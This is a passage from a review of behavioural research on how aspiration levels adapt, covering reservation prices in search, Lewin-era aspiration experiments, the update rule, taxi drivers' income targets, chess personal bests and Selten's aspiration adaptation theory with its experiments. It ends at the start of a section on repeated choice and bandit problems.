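So far the thresholds have stayed fixed or followed a schedule. Simon also expected aspirations to respond to what the searcher finds. van Baal (2026), in *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, asks whether this happens within a single search. In his example, a woman wants to pay at most €600 for a refrigerator. She raises her limit to €700 after seeing it for €800, then to €750 after seeing it for €1,000. She buys it for €720.

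His model adapts an equation from the work of Lewin and colleagues on aspiration levels, in which the level moves in proportion to the attainment discrepancy, the gap between performance and aspiration. For a buyer, performance is the lowest price she has found so far, *M*<sub>*t*</sub>. Her reservation price after *t* quotes is *R*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the estimated equation is

*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = −2.58 + 0.98*R*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + 0.35 max(0, *M*<sub>*t*</sub> − *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) + 0.78 min(0, *M*<sub>*t*</sub> − *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

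If the lowest price is above her reservation price, the third term raises the reservation price by 35 cents for each euro of the gap. If the lowest price is below it, the last term lowers it by 78 cents per euro. The first two terms produce a small downward drift, so a disappointing price doesn't always make her willing to pay more. A buyer with a reservation price of €300 goes up to about €312 if the lowest price is €360, but comes down slightly if it is €320. If it is €240, she drops to about €244.

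The estimates come from an online experiment with 428 members of a German consumer panel, aged 15 to 79. Each went through eight simulated purchases of an unnamed product that they could resell for €100 or €400 in play money. Visiting a seller cost €5 or €20, and participants didn't know the distribution of prices. Their final balances determined their chances of winning one of fifteen €20 vouchers.

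Participants stated the most they would pay before the first visit and again after each visit that didn't end in a purchase. Under the rules, the computer drew a price at random, and they bought at that price if it was no higher than the amount stated. This gives people a reason to answer truthfully, since their answer affects whether they buy but not what they pay. In the eight rounds he analysed, van Baal switched off these purchases so that they wouldn't cut searches short, but he kept them in three similar rounds to make the procedure credible.

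Searches were short, averaging 2.34 sellers. About 98.5 percent of the time, participants bought at the best price they had seen, and in about one in ten purchases they went back to a seller they had turned down. A buyer with a fixed reservation price would never go back, so these returns are some evidence, apart from the stated amounts, that reservation prices changed.

The asymmetry is less certain. For a buyer, a lower reservation price is a higher standard, so these estimates amount to ratcheting within a single search. But the difference between 0.35 and 0.78 is only weakly significant (one-sided *p* = 0.097) when the standard errors allow for repeated answers from the same person. Van Baal's measurement method may also exaggerate the difference. People who see a price below their reservation price and buy do not state a new reservation price. The downward movements therefore come from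 people who turned down a price they had earlier said they would accept, and who then had to state a lower one to be consistent. The upward movement is more certain, because most people who see only unacceptable prices keep searching and state a new reservation price.

### Adaptation or learning?

A rational buyer who doesn't know the distribution of prices, like the one in Rothschild's model, would also raise her reservation price after a run of high quotes. Casner tested a broad class of searches with an unknown distribution and found that searchers did become less demanding as they learned. Many began with a very demanding threshold to see what the market offered, then adjusted it. He suggests that learning may also explain why people return to offers they have refused.

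van Baal compared his equation with a regression meant to represent a rational learner, and his equation fitted better. But it includes the buyer's previous reservation price, which by itself predicts most of the next one, and the learner's regression does not. That regression uses the average and spread of the prices seen, the cost of a visit and the number of visits. Most of its estimates have the signs that optimal search predicts. Reservation prices were higher when the average price was higher and lower when prices were more spread out, and they rose with the number of visits.

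The cost of a visit had no detectable effect, which is harder to reconcile with optimal search. For the €400 product, a buyer who knew the price distribution should raise her reservation price from about €309 to €357 when the cost of a visit rises from €5 to €20. A buyer still learning the distribution should also respond to the cost. The lack of a detectable effect suggests that participants weren't calculating optimal reservation prices, but they could still have been learning about prices and using a rough rule to act on what they learned. Van Baal says the comparison is not conclusive.

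Varying the order of the quotes could help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a buyer starts at €300 and sees prices of €360 and €330. She ends at about €308 under van Baal's equation if she sees the higher price first, and at €302 if she sees it second. A learner who treats prices as independent draws from one distribution ends at the same figure in either order. But van Baal showed every participant the same sequence of prices in a given situation, so his experiment doesn't allow this comparison.

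In *Quasi-rational search under incomplete information*, Butler and Loomes (1997) examined whether the order of price quotes matters. They gave people too little information for any strategy to count as optimal, and compared a satisficing model with changing aspirations against the "bounce rules" of the economist John Hey. Under the simplest of these rules, a buyer keeps asking for prices until one is higher than the one before. The results favoured the aspiration model, and the order of the quotes did not matter to the participants. This is consistent with learning, and is evidence against any rule that simply moves the threshold towards the latest price. Butler and Loomes also developed a simpler version of their model in which order has an effect, and suggested that people use more or less sophisticated rules depending on what is at stake.

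The New York students knew the distribution, so they could learn nothing about the remaining options from a run of poor ones. If disappointment alone lowered standards, their thresholds should have fallen, but they showed little sign of doing so. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differed and the rounds lasted two minutes at most, but it suggests that changes in thresholds during a search depend on having something to learn. A cleaner experiment would show the same disappointing prices to buyers who know the distribution and buyers who don't. The learning explanation predicts that only buyers who don't know the distribution will become willing to pay more, whereas aspiration adaptation predicts that both groups will.

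## Do people raise their targets after success?

People usually aim higher after reaching a goal and lower after missing one. The first evidence came from Kurt Lewin's students in Berlin around 1930. Tamara Dembo, who was studying anger, gave people unsolvable problems and found that many grew angry with themselves. She used the idea of an aspiration level to explain why they counted their performance as a failure.

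Ferdinand Hoppe then studied the aspiration level itself. He gave people simple tasks, let them work much as they liked, and inferred from their remarks and behaviour which results felt like success to them. Papania (1953), in *The Effects of Failure on Goal-Setting Behavior of Schizophrenic and Normal Subjects*, illustrates Hoppe's findings with target shooting. Someone who expects to hit the fifth ring from the centre is disappointed to hit the seventh. After several more shots in the seventh and eighth rings, she expects no better, and a shot in the sixth now pleases her.

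According to Sternek, Hoppe found in *Erfolg und Misserfolg* that people raised their level of aspiration only after repeated successes that they credited to themselves and not to circumstances. He also distinguished a person's immediate goal from an underlying ideal goal, which stays fairly constant. A shooter who has always wanted to hit the bull's-eye may aim for the sixth ring today and the fifth tomorrow, while her ideal goal stays the same.

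Margarete Jucknat made the method more exact. She laid out paper mazes in order, from the smallest and easiest to the largest and hardest, and asked people to choose one and solve it at another table. Their choice showed their aspiration level. She controlled whether people succeeded by slipping in mazes that had no solution, so that one group failed first and then succeeded, while another did the reverse. Her results confirmed Hoppe's.

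In 1944 Lewin, Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears reviewed this work. They explained people's choices by how attractive success is and how painful failure is at each level of difficulty, and by how likely success and failure seem. Success at a harder task is more attractive and failure is less painful, so people would always choose the hardest task if they ignored their chances of success.

Suppose solving a medium maze is worth 4 to someone and failing it is worth −2, while solving a hard maze is worth 8 and failing it is worth −1. She thinks she has a 70 percent chance of solving the medium maze and a 20 percent chance of solving the hard one. Trying the medium maze is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2 on average, and trying the hard one only 0.8. A few successes raise her estimates to 90 and 50 percent. Now the medium maze is worth 3.4 and the hard one 3.5, so she switches to the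 hard one. She values success and failure the same as before, and has only learned that she is good at mazes. As with the buyers in the previous section, a person's standard may change only because of what she has learned.

### Exceptions

Hoppe saw some people quit after a single success and others keep trying for the same goal through repeated failures. He thought both groups wanted to protect their self-regard, the first by quitting before a failure could spoil their success.

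Failure can even raise goals. Papania gave addition problems and a test of dexterity with tweezers to 32 patients with schizophrenia and 32 people without it, and told them that the tasks measured intelligence and mechanical ability. After a run of successes, each person went through five rounds of one failure followed by two successes. When they failed, half of them reached only 50 percent of their goal and the other half reached 90 percent. Among the people without schizophrenia, those who failed badly set higher goals afterwards than they had while succeeding. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because they also set higher goals than the people who had narrowly failed. Jucknat had noticed something similar when people failed at a goal that mattered to how they saw themselves, and doing well on a supposed intelligence test may well be such a goal.

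Whether people appear to raise their targets after success also depends on what they take "aspiration level" to mean. Papania describes work by Rosalind Gould, who found that when asked for their aspiration level, some people gave the score they expected, while others gave the lowest or highest they could imagine. Another psychologist, Holt, asked people for all three estimates. Their highest estimates were two-thirds of a point above their last score after successes, compared with about four points in neutral conditions and more than 18 after failures. Their lowest estimates rose after success and fell after failure.

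The 18 points don't necessarily mean that failure made people more ambitious. Someone who aims for 100, scores 80 and then aims for 90 has lowered her goal by 10, but her new goal is 10 points above her last score. Many of the early studies reported this gap between the last score and the next goal, which can widen even when both are falling.

Other people's results also affect the targets people set. Sherif (1951) cites the 1944 review as clear support for the view that people judge their own performance within a frame of reference. In an experiment by Anderson and Brandt, which Papania also describes, fifth-grade pupils saw everyone's scores posted. The weakest pupils set goals well above their last results, and the strongest set goals well below theirs. The strongest may have been modest or realized that an unusually good score is partly luck.

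People usually raise their goals after success in short tasks where they get a score and immediately name the next goal. This pattern is well established, but how far the goal moves and whether it keeps moving are less clear. There are so many exceptions that a single percentage for how many people raise their goals would mean little. *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies* (Ricciuti, 1951) lists tasks ranging from arithmetic to athletics, and some experimenters gave participants invented scores while others gave real ones or none.

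### The update rule

Researchers commonly describe the movement with the equation

*A*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *A*<sub>*t*</sub> + *α*(*P*<sub>*t*</sub> − *A*<sub>*t*</sub>) + *b*

where *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the aspiration level in round *t* and *P*<sub>*t*</sub> is performance. The term in brackets is the attainment discrepancy, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the share of it that goes into the next aspiration. The constant *b* is a push upward or downward that doesn't depend on the result. van Baal, whose equation for reservation prices is a variant, traces the rule to the 1944 review and to a 1992 paper by the management researcher Theresa Lant.

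Suppose someone starts with an aspiration of 100, performs at 120 every time and has an *α* of 0.5. The table shows how the aspiration changes without a constant push and with a push of 5 per round.

| Round | Aspiration, *b* = 0 | Performance minus aspiration | Aspiration, *b* = 5 | Performance minus aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 115 | 5 |
| 3 | 115 | 5 | 122.5 | −2.5 |
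| 4 | 117.5 | 2.5 | 126.25 | −6.25 |
| In the long run | 120 | 0 | 130 | −10 |

Without the push, the person's aspiration rises toward 120, the level she already achieves, but never exceeds it. The same performance that beat her goal by 20 in the first round therefore barely beats it in the fourth.

With the push, she fails in every round from the third on. Her aspiration settles where failure lowers it by as much as the push raises it, so that *α*(*P* − *A*) + *b* = 0, or *A* = *P* + *b*/*α*. In this example, that is 120 + 5/0.5 = 130. If *α* were only 0.1, her aspiration would settle at 170, because a failure of a given size would lower it less. Someone who seems to barely respond to results can therefore end up with the most unrealistic goal. If *b* is negative, her aspiration settles below her performance and she stays satisfied.

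Lewin and his co-authors thought that people tend to keep their aspirations above their performance, which corresponds to a positive *b*. The reservation price in Van Baal's equation drifts downward for the same reason, since a buyer aims higher by trying to pay less. If the lowest price known to his average buyer stayed at €360, her reservation price would eventually fall to about €334 and she would never accept €360, though few buyers would search for that long.

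Ratcheting has a similar effect when results vary. Suppose someone's performance alternates between 110 and 130, and she moves her aspiration half of the way toward her latest result after a success but only a quarter of the way after a failure. Her aspiration ends up alternating between 126 after a success and 122 after a failure. Its average of 124 is above her average performance of 120, whereas if she moved it half of the way each time, it would average exactly 120. Ratcheting therefore makes failure more common, but it doesn't raise the aspiration forever, because as the aspiration rises, successes exceed it by less and failures fall short of it by more.

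### When a higher target raises performance

These examples assume that performance stays the same whatever the target, but people often work harder when the target is higher. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham based their goal-setting theory on the finding that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than with easy or vague ones.

Suppose that performance is 60 plus half the aspiration. A person who aims for 100 achieves 110, raises her aspiration halfway to that level, to 105, then achieves 112.5, and so on until both reach 120. If an extra 5 is added to her aspiration each round, it settles at 140 and her performance at 130. She then misses her goal by 10, but an employer might still be pleased because she performs 10 better than she would have without the increase.

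The target stops rising because each point added to it raises performance by only half a point. If each added point raised performance by a full point, someone who beat her target once would beat it by the same amount every time, and the target would rise without end. For people, limits of strength, skill and time eventually reduce how much a higher target improves performance. An observer who sees only the early rounds can't tell whether the target will level off, since in both cases it rises after every success.

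### Closing gaps and opening new ones

The update rule describes goals but doesn't explain why anyone would raise them. Control theory, which psychologists adapted from engineering, treats a person rather like a thermostat. The person compares her situation with a standard and acts to reduce any difference. If there is none, she has no reason to act. She closely resembles Simon's satisficer.

Albert Bandura, the psychologist behind social cognitive theory, argued that closing the gap between performance and a goal is only half of motivation. In his view, people first create the gap by choosing a goal above their present performance, then work to close it. Once they succeed, those who are confident of their abilities usually set a higher goal, which creates a new gap. Locke and Latham agreed that setting goals is mainly a way of creating gaps.

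Control theorists replied that setting a new goal above current performance may help a person reach a higher-level goal they already have. A runner who wants to qualify for a championship in the spring may aim for a slightly faster time each month to get closer to the qualifying time. This resembles Hoppe's distinction between momentary and ideal goals. On this account, the runner should stop raising her monthly goal when she reaches the qualifying time, unless she has some further aim, whereas on Bandura's she may carry on for as long as she thinks she can do better.

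Bandura and Daniel Cervone (1983) gave 90 students doing strenuous exercise a goal, information about their performance, both, or neither. Only the students given both worked much harder. The most dissatisfied and the most confident students increased their effort most. This shows that comparing results with a standard affects effort, but both theories predict that.

Remus Ilies and Timothy Judge (2005) followed the same people over several rounds of a task and found that they raised the goals they set themselves after positive feedback and lowered them after negative feedback. Raising a goal created a new gap between goal and performance, which counts against the simplest control theory, in which the standard is given and people only act to meet it. It doesn't refute the version with several levels of goals, because Charles Scherbaum and Jeffrey Vancouver (2010) showed that a computer model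 built only to reduce gaps could raise its own lower-level goals.

Vancouver and colleagues challenged the idea that confidence improves performance. In experiments published in 2002, they raised players' confidence in a game of logical guessing, and the players then did worse. Control theory can explain this, since people who think they have nearly reached a goal have less reason to try hard. Bandura and Locke disputed what the game showed about confidence in ordinary work. Even if Vancouver was right about the game, the experiments concern effort toward a given goal. People who ease off as they approach one goal may still set a higher one next.

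Asking people for a goal before every round of an experiment encourages them to change it, and the encouragement grows as the rounds continue. Someone who gives the same number five times may feel that she is not cooperating. Outside the laboratory, people don't have to name a goal, and Greve points out in *Structuring the situation* that within firms, other people usually assign it.

### Taxi drivers

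New York taxi drivers can choose when to end a shift, which makes them useful for studying everyday targets. Colin Camerer and colleagues (1997) reported that many drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. The researchers suggested that drivers had a loose daily income target and went home when they reached it.

Drivers who stop work once they reach a daily income target earn somewhat less than they could for the same hours. Suppose a driver wants $200 a day and earns $20 an hour on Monday and $25 on Tuesday. She works ten hours on Monday and eight on Tuesday and makes $400. For the same 18 hours, she could have made $405 by working nine hours each day, or $410 by working eight on Monday and ten on Tuesday.

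The tendency to quit early on good days was strongest among inexperienced drivers, and experienced ones showed less of it or none. If drivers had income targets, many seem to have dropped them with practice rather than raised them. Measurement errors can also make it seem that drivers quit early on good days. Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing income by hours, so a record that overstates a driver's hours makes the day look both longer and worse paid. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using what other drivers earned on the same day.

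Henry Farber, a labour economist, reached different results. In a 2008 study, he estimated a model in which taxi drivers could have an income target. The estimated target varied greatly from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. In 2015 he used records of all New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, whether or not they could have expected the higher earnings. New drivers who didn't do this were more likely to leave the job, and those who stayed learned to do it. On this evidence, fixed income targets are at most a habit of a minority of drivers or a mistake that beginners make.

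Neil Thakral and Linh Tô (2021) found a possible reason for the two sides' disagreement. Drivers were more likely to stop after earning more than usual, but recent earnings had a much stronger effect than money earned early in the shift. In their model, a driver has a target, or reference point, that adjusts to her earnings after a delay. If she earns an extra $50 in the first hour, by evening she expects to earn more that day and keeps driving. If she earns it in the last hour, her target hasn't adjusted yet, so she goes home. The target rises with success within hours, but the rise reflects that day's earnings and doesn't imply a higher target the next morning.

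A 2020 study by Artinger and colleagues supports fixed aspiration levels. Drivers could barely predict their hourly earnings, which would make it hard to plan their hours around those earnings. The researchers compared two utility-based models with four satisficing rules as predictors of when drivers would end their shifts. For the vast majority of drivers, the best predictor was a rule of stopping after either a fixed number of hours or a fixed income. Neither level changed over time in these models.

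A fixed-hours rule doesn't produce the costly pattern that Camerer and colleagues described, because a driver who always works nine hours earns more on a good day. So Farber can be right that most drivers don't quit early on good days, even if many stop at a set level. His finding that drivers work longer when pay is better is harder to reconcile with fixed levels. A fixed level predicts best among the six models, but it could still move in ways those models didn't allow for.

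If income targets do stay fixed, the update rule can explain why. A driver who goes home at $200 earns about $200, so her performance hardly ever exceeds her aspiration by enough to raise it. A positive *b* would still raise the target every day, so a stable target is evidence against a constant urge for more. It is much weaker evidence of what she would do if she regularly earned $250, because stopping at $200 keeps her from the large successes that might change her target.

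### Personal bests

Chess players' best ratings are a clearer case of a target that rises. A player's rating goes up when she wins and down when she loses, and her highest rating is easy to remember. Ashton Anderson and Etan Green (2018) examined 133 million games and found that players put in effort to set a new personal best and quit once they had done so. Like some of Hoppe's subjects, a player who stops at that moment avoids a failure right after her success.

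In the short run this looks like satisficing, since the player reaches a standard and stops. But the success also sets a new standard. If a player whose best was 1,600 reaches 1,608, her best becomes 1,608 and stays there even if she falls back to 1,550. Under the update rule, her target moves all the way to her new result after a success and doesn't move after a failure, which is the most extreme form of ratcheting.

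Even a target based on a personal best tends to rise more slowly over time. If a runner's times vary randomly around the same average, her second race has a one in two chance of beating her first, her tenth has a one in ten chance of being her best so far, and her hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. She can expect about two new bests in the nine races after her first, but only two or three more in the next 90. A personal best keeps improving quickly only if the person's average performance also improves.

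The chess records show how players behaved around their personal bests, which by definition only go up. They don't show that every player made each new best her next goal. Someone who was delighted to reach 1,600 might not care about 1,608. The taxi studies have the opposite limitation, because the researchers had to infer drivers' targets from when they stopped working.

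## How are aspirations adjusted when there are several goals?

A manager who wants both profit and market share needs an aspiration level for each, and a way to decide which to raise when she can't raise both. Simon gave each pay-off its own minimum but didn't explain how the minimums would change relative to one another. The economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten proposed a procedure in 1962, in a German article on what they called aspiration adaptation theory. Selten (1996) presented it more formally, and for the first time in English, in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*.

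The update rule for a single goal adjusts the aspiration level after a result is known. Sauermann and Selten's manager also adjusts her aspirations before she acts, as she finds out what is feasible.

### The procedure

The manager starts with a list of goal variables, such as this year's profit and market share. She has no rate at which extra share would make up for lost profit, so she doesn't trade one off against the other. Each variable has a scale of possible aspiration levels, and together the scales form a grid in which each point is a combination of levels. She begins at one of these points, perhaps last year's.

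She also has an urgency order, which ranks the goals by how much she wants to raise each one next. The order can change as she moves around the grid, because a goal may matter less once it reaches a decent level. If her starting point is feasible, she tries to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If she can't, she tries the next most urgent, and so on. After each successful step, she tries again from the new point. When she can't raise any goal by a step, she stops and carries out the plan for that point.

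If the starting point isn't feasible, she lowers one particular goal, called the retreat variable, a step at a time until she reaches a feasible point. From there she tries to move up as before.

Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, defended leaving out trade-offs by arguing that nobody can make them consistently. Checking a set of preferences for consistency is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of preferences grows. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because such problems can be easy when they are small, and a manager with two or three goals may have a small one. A better reason for leaving out trade-offs is that she may not know what a point of market share is worth, just as the Milwaukee administrators couldn't measure the return on supervising a playground.

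### A worked example

A firm's profit can be 10, 20, 30 or 40, and its market share can be 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent. A pair of levels is feasible if profit plus twice the share is at most 80, which rules out only (40, 25). The manager doesn't know this rule, but she can find out whether any particular pair is feasible. The table shows her path from (20, 10) under two urgency orders.

| | Profit always first | Share first once profit reaches 30 |
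|---|---|---|
| Start | (20, 10) | (20, 10) |
| Step 1 | (30, 10) | (30, 10) |
| Step 2 | (40, 10) | (30, 15) |
| Step 3 | (40, 15) | (30, 20) |
| Step 4 | (40, 20) | (30, 25) |
| Next attempt | (40, 25), not feasible | (40, 25), not feasible |

Either way, within one decision, she keeps improving her plan until she can't raise one goal without lowering the other, whereas Simon's job seeker takes the first job that meets all her minimums. Someone who maximized a weighted sum of profit and share would also end at (40, 20) or (30, 25), whatever positive weights she used, so an observer who saw only the final plan couldn't tell her from the satisficer.

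Selten's manager never compares (40, 20) with (30, 25), as a maximizer would, so her choice can depend on the firm's earlier positions. For example, one manager always puts share first, uses profit as her retreat variable, and has kept her firm at (40, 20) for years. In a bad year the limit falls from 80 to 60. She lowers profit to 30 and then to 20, and stops at (20, 20) because she can't raise either goal from there. When the limit returns to 80, she raises share to 25 and then profit to 30. The firm is now at (30, 25), although its possibilities and her urgency order are the same as before the bad year. A maximizer who preferred (40, 20) would have gone back to it.

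How far the manager raises her aspirations also depends on the grid. If the limit were 88, a firm with a profit of 40 could have a share of 24 percent, but a manager at (40, 20) would stay there because her next step is 25. If the limit rose to 90, she would reach (40, 25) and stop only because both scales end there. If the scales had no top, she would raise her aspirations again whenever the limit rose enough to make another step feasible.

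Raising the aspiration level for one goal never lowers the level for another. For example, a minimum level of product safety holds however urgent profit becomes, which isn't guaranteed in a firm that attends to its goals one after another. The safety level can fall only if the starting point isn't feasible and safety is the retreat variable.

### Running a monopoly

To test the theory, researchers need people to state their goals while they work. Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012), in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, asked 63 people to run a simulated monopoly for 50 periods and earn as much profit as possible over the whole game. Participants knew which variables affected which others, in what direction and whether there was a delay, but not how large the effects were, so they couldn't have calculated the best policy.

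In each period, participants chose one or more short-term variables to control, such as profit, product quality or brand awareness, and set an aspiration level for each. They could change the variables and the levels as often as they liked before acting. The software told them whether they could reach all the levels at once and whether they could improve any of them. Selten compared this to top managers asking their departments what the departments can achieve. In 92 percent of cases, participants ended a period with more than one goal.

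For people with several goals, the theory makes three predictions:

- If their aspirations are feasible and they can improve at least one, they raise exactly one.
- If their aspirations aren't feasible, they lower exactly one.
- If their aspirations are feasible and they can't improve any, they go on to the next period.

The software let participants depart from the theory, for example by raising their aspirations for two goals at once. Selten and colleagues still found that participants' changes to their aspirations agreed strongly with the theory's basic principles.

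In many cases the aspirations then almost stopped moving. An earlier report on the monopoly, *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch, 2008), described nearly stationary situations in which the levels did not change significantly over several periods. Participants who reached such a situation tended to earn more than those who didn't. Some of them then departed from the theory by leaving it to look for a more profitable one.

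These departures show that the stated aspirations were not the participants' final aims. Participants' pay rose with total profit, so someone who had met all her goals for the period still had a reason to ask whether different goals would earn her more. The experiment is good evidence of how people manage a problem too complicated to optimize, but for this reason it is much weaker evidence that they are content once they have met their goals.

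Participants who kept the same goals for longer also earned more. Their success may explain their persistence, since people whose goals are working have little reason to change them. The choice of goals may matter more. A participant who watched only current profit could raise it by neglecting quality and advertising, but lose customers later. Selten called a set of goals adequate if it allowed a participant to control profit, quality and brand awareness. People who used adequate goals in more periods tended to earn more. The most successful participant used them in every period and made more than 94 percent of the profit a computer could achieve with full knowledge of the equations. People who understood the market better would probably have chosen better goals and also set better levels for them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goals.

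### Waiting for a crisis

Selten also tested the theory in a task with uncertainty, in which participants each ran a financial institution for up to 60 periods. *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung* describes the rules. The institution started with 100 units of its own capital and could borrow about three times as much at 3.5 percent interest. It could invest in safer projects with a nominal return of 11 percent or riskier ones with 25 percent. In a normal period, an average of 6 percent of the safer projects and 14 percent of the riskier ones defaulted. In a crisis, these averages rose to 19.6 and 61 percent.

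Participants knew that they would very probably face at least one crisis and that defaults would be several times higher during it, but they did not know exactly how much higher. They could learn the normal default rates from experience. If their losses exceeded their capital, the game ended for them and they kept only a quarter of their accumulated profit.

At the actual default rates, a participant who borrows 300 units and invests them with her own 100 in riskier projects makes about 19.5 in an average normal period. In an average crisis, she loses about 215, more than twice her capital. If she invests only her own 100 in the same projects, she makes 7.5 in a normal period and loses about 51 in a crisis, so she survives.

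Half of the 136 participants, all economics students in Berlin or Kiel, directly entered the amounts to borrow and invest. The other half stated goals, and the software found a balance sheet to match. They could choose goals such as profit at given default rates, the ratio of debt to capital, or the highest default rates that the institution could survive. A participant who sets a minimum for survivable default rates only has to decide which crises to prepare for, without estimating how likely each one is.

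People who entered the amounts directly tended to take more risk as the calm periods went by, while the risk taken by people who stated goals stayed roughly level on average before the first crisis. Selten measured risk as the profit or loss a participant could expect if a crisis struck in that period. The groups' trends differed significantly (one-sided *p* = 0.004). Selten argues that people who set amounts directly learn from the good results of calm periods, although those results contain no information about crises. People who must state how bad a crisis they want to survive, he argues, notice that they have learned nothing new about crises.

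However, steady risk isn't necessarily low risk. Of the people who stated goals, 51 percent became insolvent, compared with 44 percent of the others, which was not a significant difference. Among the survivors, those who stated goals earned more, averaging 348 units against 258. But this comparison leaves out the roughly half of participants who became insolvent, including everyone who took too much risk at the wrong time. Among all participants, those who stated goals averaged 189 and the others 168, and Selten gave no significance test because the standard ones didn't apply. This first experiment therefore supports his claim about the trend in risk better than his claim that stating goals leads to better results.

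The experiment also measured how often each of the theory's three predictions came true. Selten subtracted from each hit rate the proportion of possible changes that the prediction allowed, since a prediction that allowed every change would always come true. With three goals that can each rise, fall or stay the same, only three of the 27 combinations raise exactly one goal and leave the others unchanged, so a random guess would match that prediction 11 percent of the time.

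| Situation and predicted response | Hit rate | Share of changes allowed | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible and improvable: raise exactly one | 0.800 | 0.131 | 0.669 |
| Not feasible: lower exactly one | 0.774 | 0.131 | 0.643 |
| Feasible and not improvable: go on | 0.859 | 0.062 | 0.797 |

The predictions did much better than chance, though people departed from them in about one case in five. Participants who remained solvent followed the theory more closely than those who didn't, and following it correlated modestly (0.24) with total pay. Selten took this as a sign that the procedure is sensible. But insolvent participants played fewer periods. If people make more irregular changes while learning the task, that alone would make those who left early appear to follow the theory less closely.

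In *Designing for Deliberative Goal-Based Decision Making in Environments with Rare Adverse Events* (2016), Hohnisch, Pittnauer and colleagues repeated the comparison with three goals fixed in advance. Participants had to set a minimum profit for a normal period, a minimum profit for a crisis, and the largest increase in default rates to plan for. Setting these goals reduced, "if not fully removed", the tendency to take more risk over time, and it improved performance.

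The theory predicts this steadiness. While the institution's capital stays at 100 units, its possibilities are the same in each period. If a participant's targets were feasible in the last period and she couldn't improve any of them, the same is true in this one, so she has no reason to change them. The design can't show whether people would have chosen to stop short of the limit, though, because the software let them go on to the next period only when their targets were feasible and they couldn't improve any of them.

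### Competing with another seller

In *Satisficing in sales competition*, Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009) studied aspirations in markets where what a seller can earn depends on a competitor. They had 128 students at the University of Jena act as sellers in pairs that changed every period. The two sellers in a market offered the same product, which cost nothing to make. If they supplied *x* and *y* units, the price was *D* − *x* − *y*, or zero if that was negative. Demand, *D*, was equally likely to be 12, 24 or 48.

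For each level of demand, a participant stated how much she would sell, how much she expected the other seller to sell, and what profit would satisfy her. Her aspirations all concerned profit, at different levels of demand, so they didn't conflict as aspirations for profit and market share do. The software checked whether her figures were consistent. For example, if demand is 24 and she plans to sell 5 units and expects her competitor to sell 8, the price will be 11 and her profit 55. An aspiration of 60 is inconsistent with these figures, so she can lower it to 55, plan to sell 6 units, or lower her estimate of her competitor's sales.

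During the first 12 periods, participants had to revise their figures until they could expect to reach all three aspirations. Their first attempt met this requirement in 3,564 of 4,608 cases. In the others, 66 percent of revisions changed an aspiration, while about 17 percent changed the participant's own sales and about 17 percent changed the sales expected from the competitor. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that lowering an aspiration is easier because it takes no calculation, whereas changing sales means thinking about the market again. The version published in 2011, *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition*, presents the result as support for aspiration adaptation theory, and the result does support the part about retreating from aspirations that aren't feasible.

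In the last 12 periods, participants could ignore the check. In each period, more than 60 percent still satisficed, meaning they could expect to reach all three aspirations, and 37 percent did so in all 12. But when the software reported that an aspiration was out of reach, participants revised their figures in only 150 of 1,368 cases. Many people seem to have satisficed because their first figures happened to fit, not because they felt a need to make them fit. Complexity may also matter. In a portfolio experiment by Güth and colleagues, people took to satisficing when the market had two possible states but were less likely to do so when it had three.

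Aspirations rose during the first 12 periods, but for the two lower levels of demand they rose only in the first four. They were higher again in the last 12 periods, perhaps partly because participants no longer had to lower the ones they couldn't reach. People who satisficed still usually asked for less than they could expect to earn. About 70 percent of them set all three aspirations below the profit implied by their own figures. Only about 3 percent of participants both chose the best quantities given what they expected from the competitor and aspired to the full profit.

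The pay rule gave participants a reason to set modest aspirations. In half of the cases, a participant earned the profit she had aspired to if her actual profit reached it, and otherwise the highest of her other aspirations that it did reach. A lower aspiration was therefore safer if she wasn't sure what her competitor would do. In a related experiment by Güth and colleagues with three sellers, participants could state several expectations about the others, which weakened this reason. Even there, 77 percent set at least one aspiration below what they could expect. Schwartz (2008), in *The role of aspirations and aspirations adaptation in explaining satisficing*, judged that Güth's experiments give "some support" to Simon's view of satisficing. In-depth interviews suggested to Schwartz that meeting profit aspirations does tend to raise them, but in a more complicated way.

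The duopoly participants raised their aspirations much less than aspiration adaptation theory predicts. In the financial experiment, people who learned that they could improve a goal raised exactly one goal 80 percent of the time. In the duopoly, the software reported only whether the aspirations were within reach. When they were, participants revised them in less than 4 percent of cases, although most could have aimed higher. The tasks also differed in other ways, including the pay rule and the presence of a competitor, but the contrast suggests that people may raise their aspirations to the limit partly because something shows them that they haven't reached it. Managers have no software that reports exactly what is feasible, so they have to ask their departments. A department that expects its answer to become its target has a reason to understate what it can do.

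## Does repeated choice turn satisficing into maximizing?

Someone who chooses where to have lunch every working day can learn from experience which place is best. Even if she starts with a loose standard, she may end up choosing the same place a maximizer would. Whether she does depends on how her standard changes, how much she remembers, and how much luck affects her results.

Theorists usually study such choices as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a gambler facing several slot machines. Each option pays a random amount from its own fixed distribution. The person doesn't know the distributions, and in each round she sees only the pay-off of the option she picked. The best option is the one with the highest average pay-off, but to find it she has to try options that may be worse.

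### Keeping score

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, studied a person who judges options only by her own past results, without estimating any probabilities. She gives each option *a* the score

*U*(*a*) = Σ(*x* − *H*)

where *x* is a past pay-off from that option and *H* is her current aspiration level. The sum covers every time she has chosen the option, so an option she has never tried scores 0. In each round she picks the option with the highest score.

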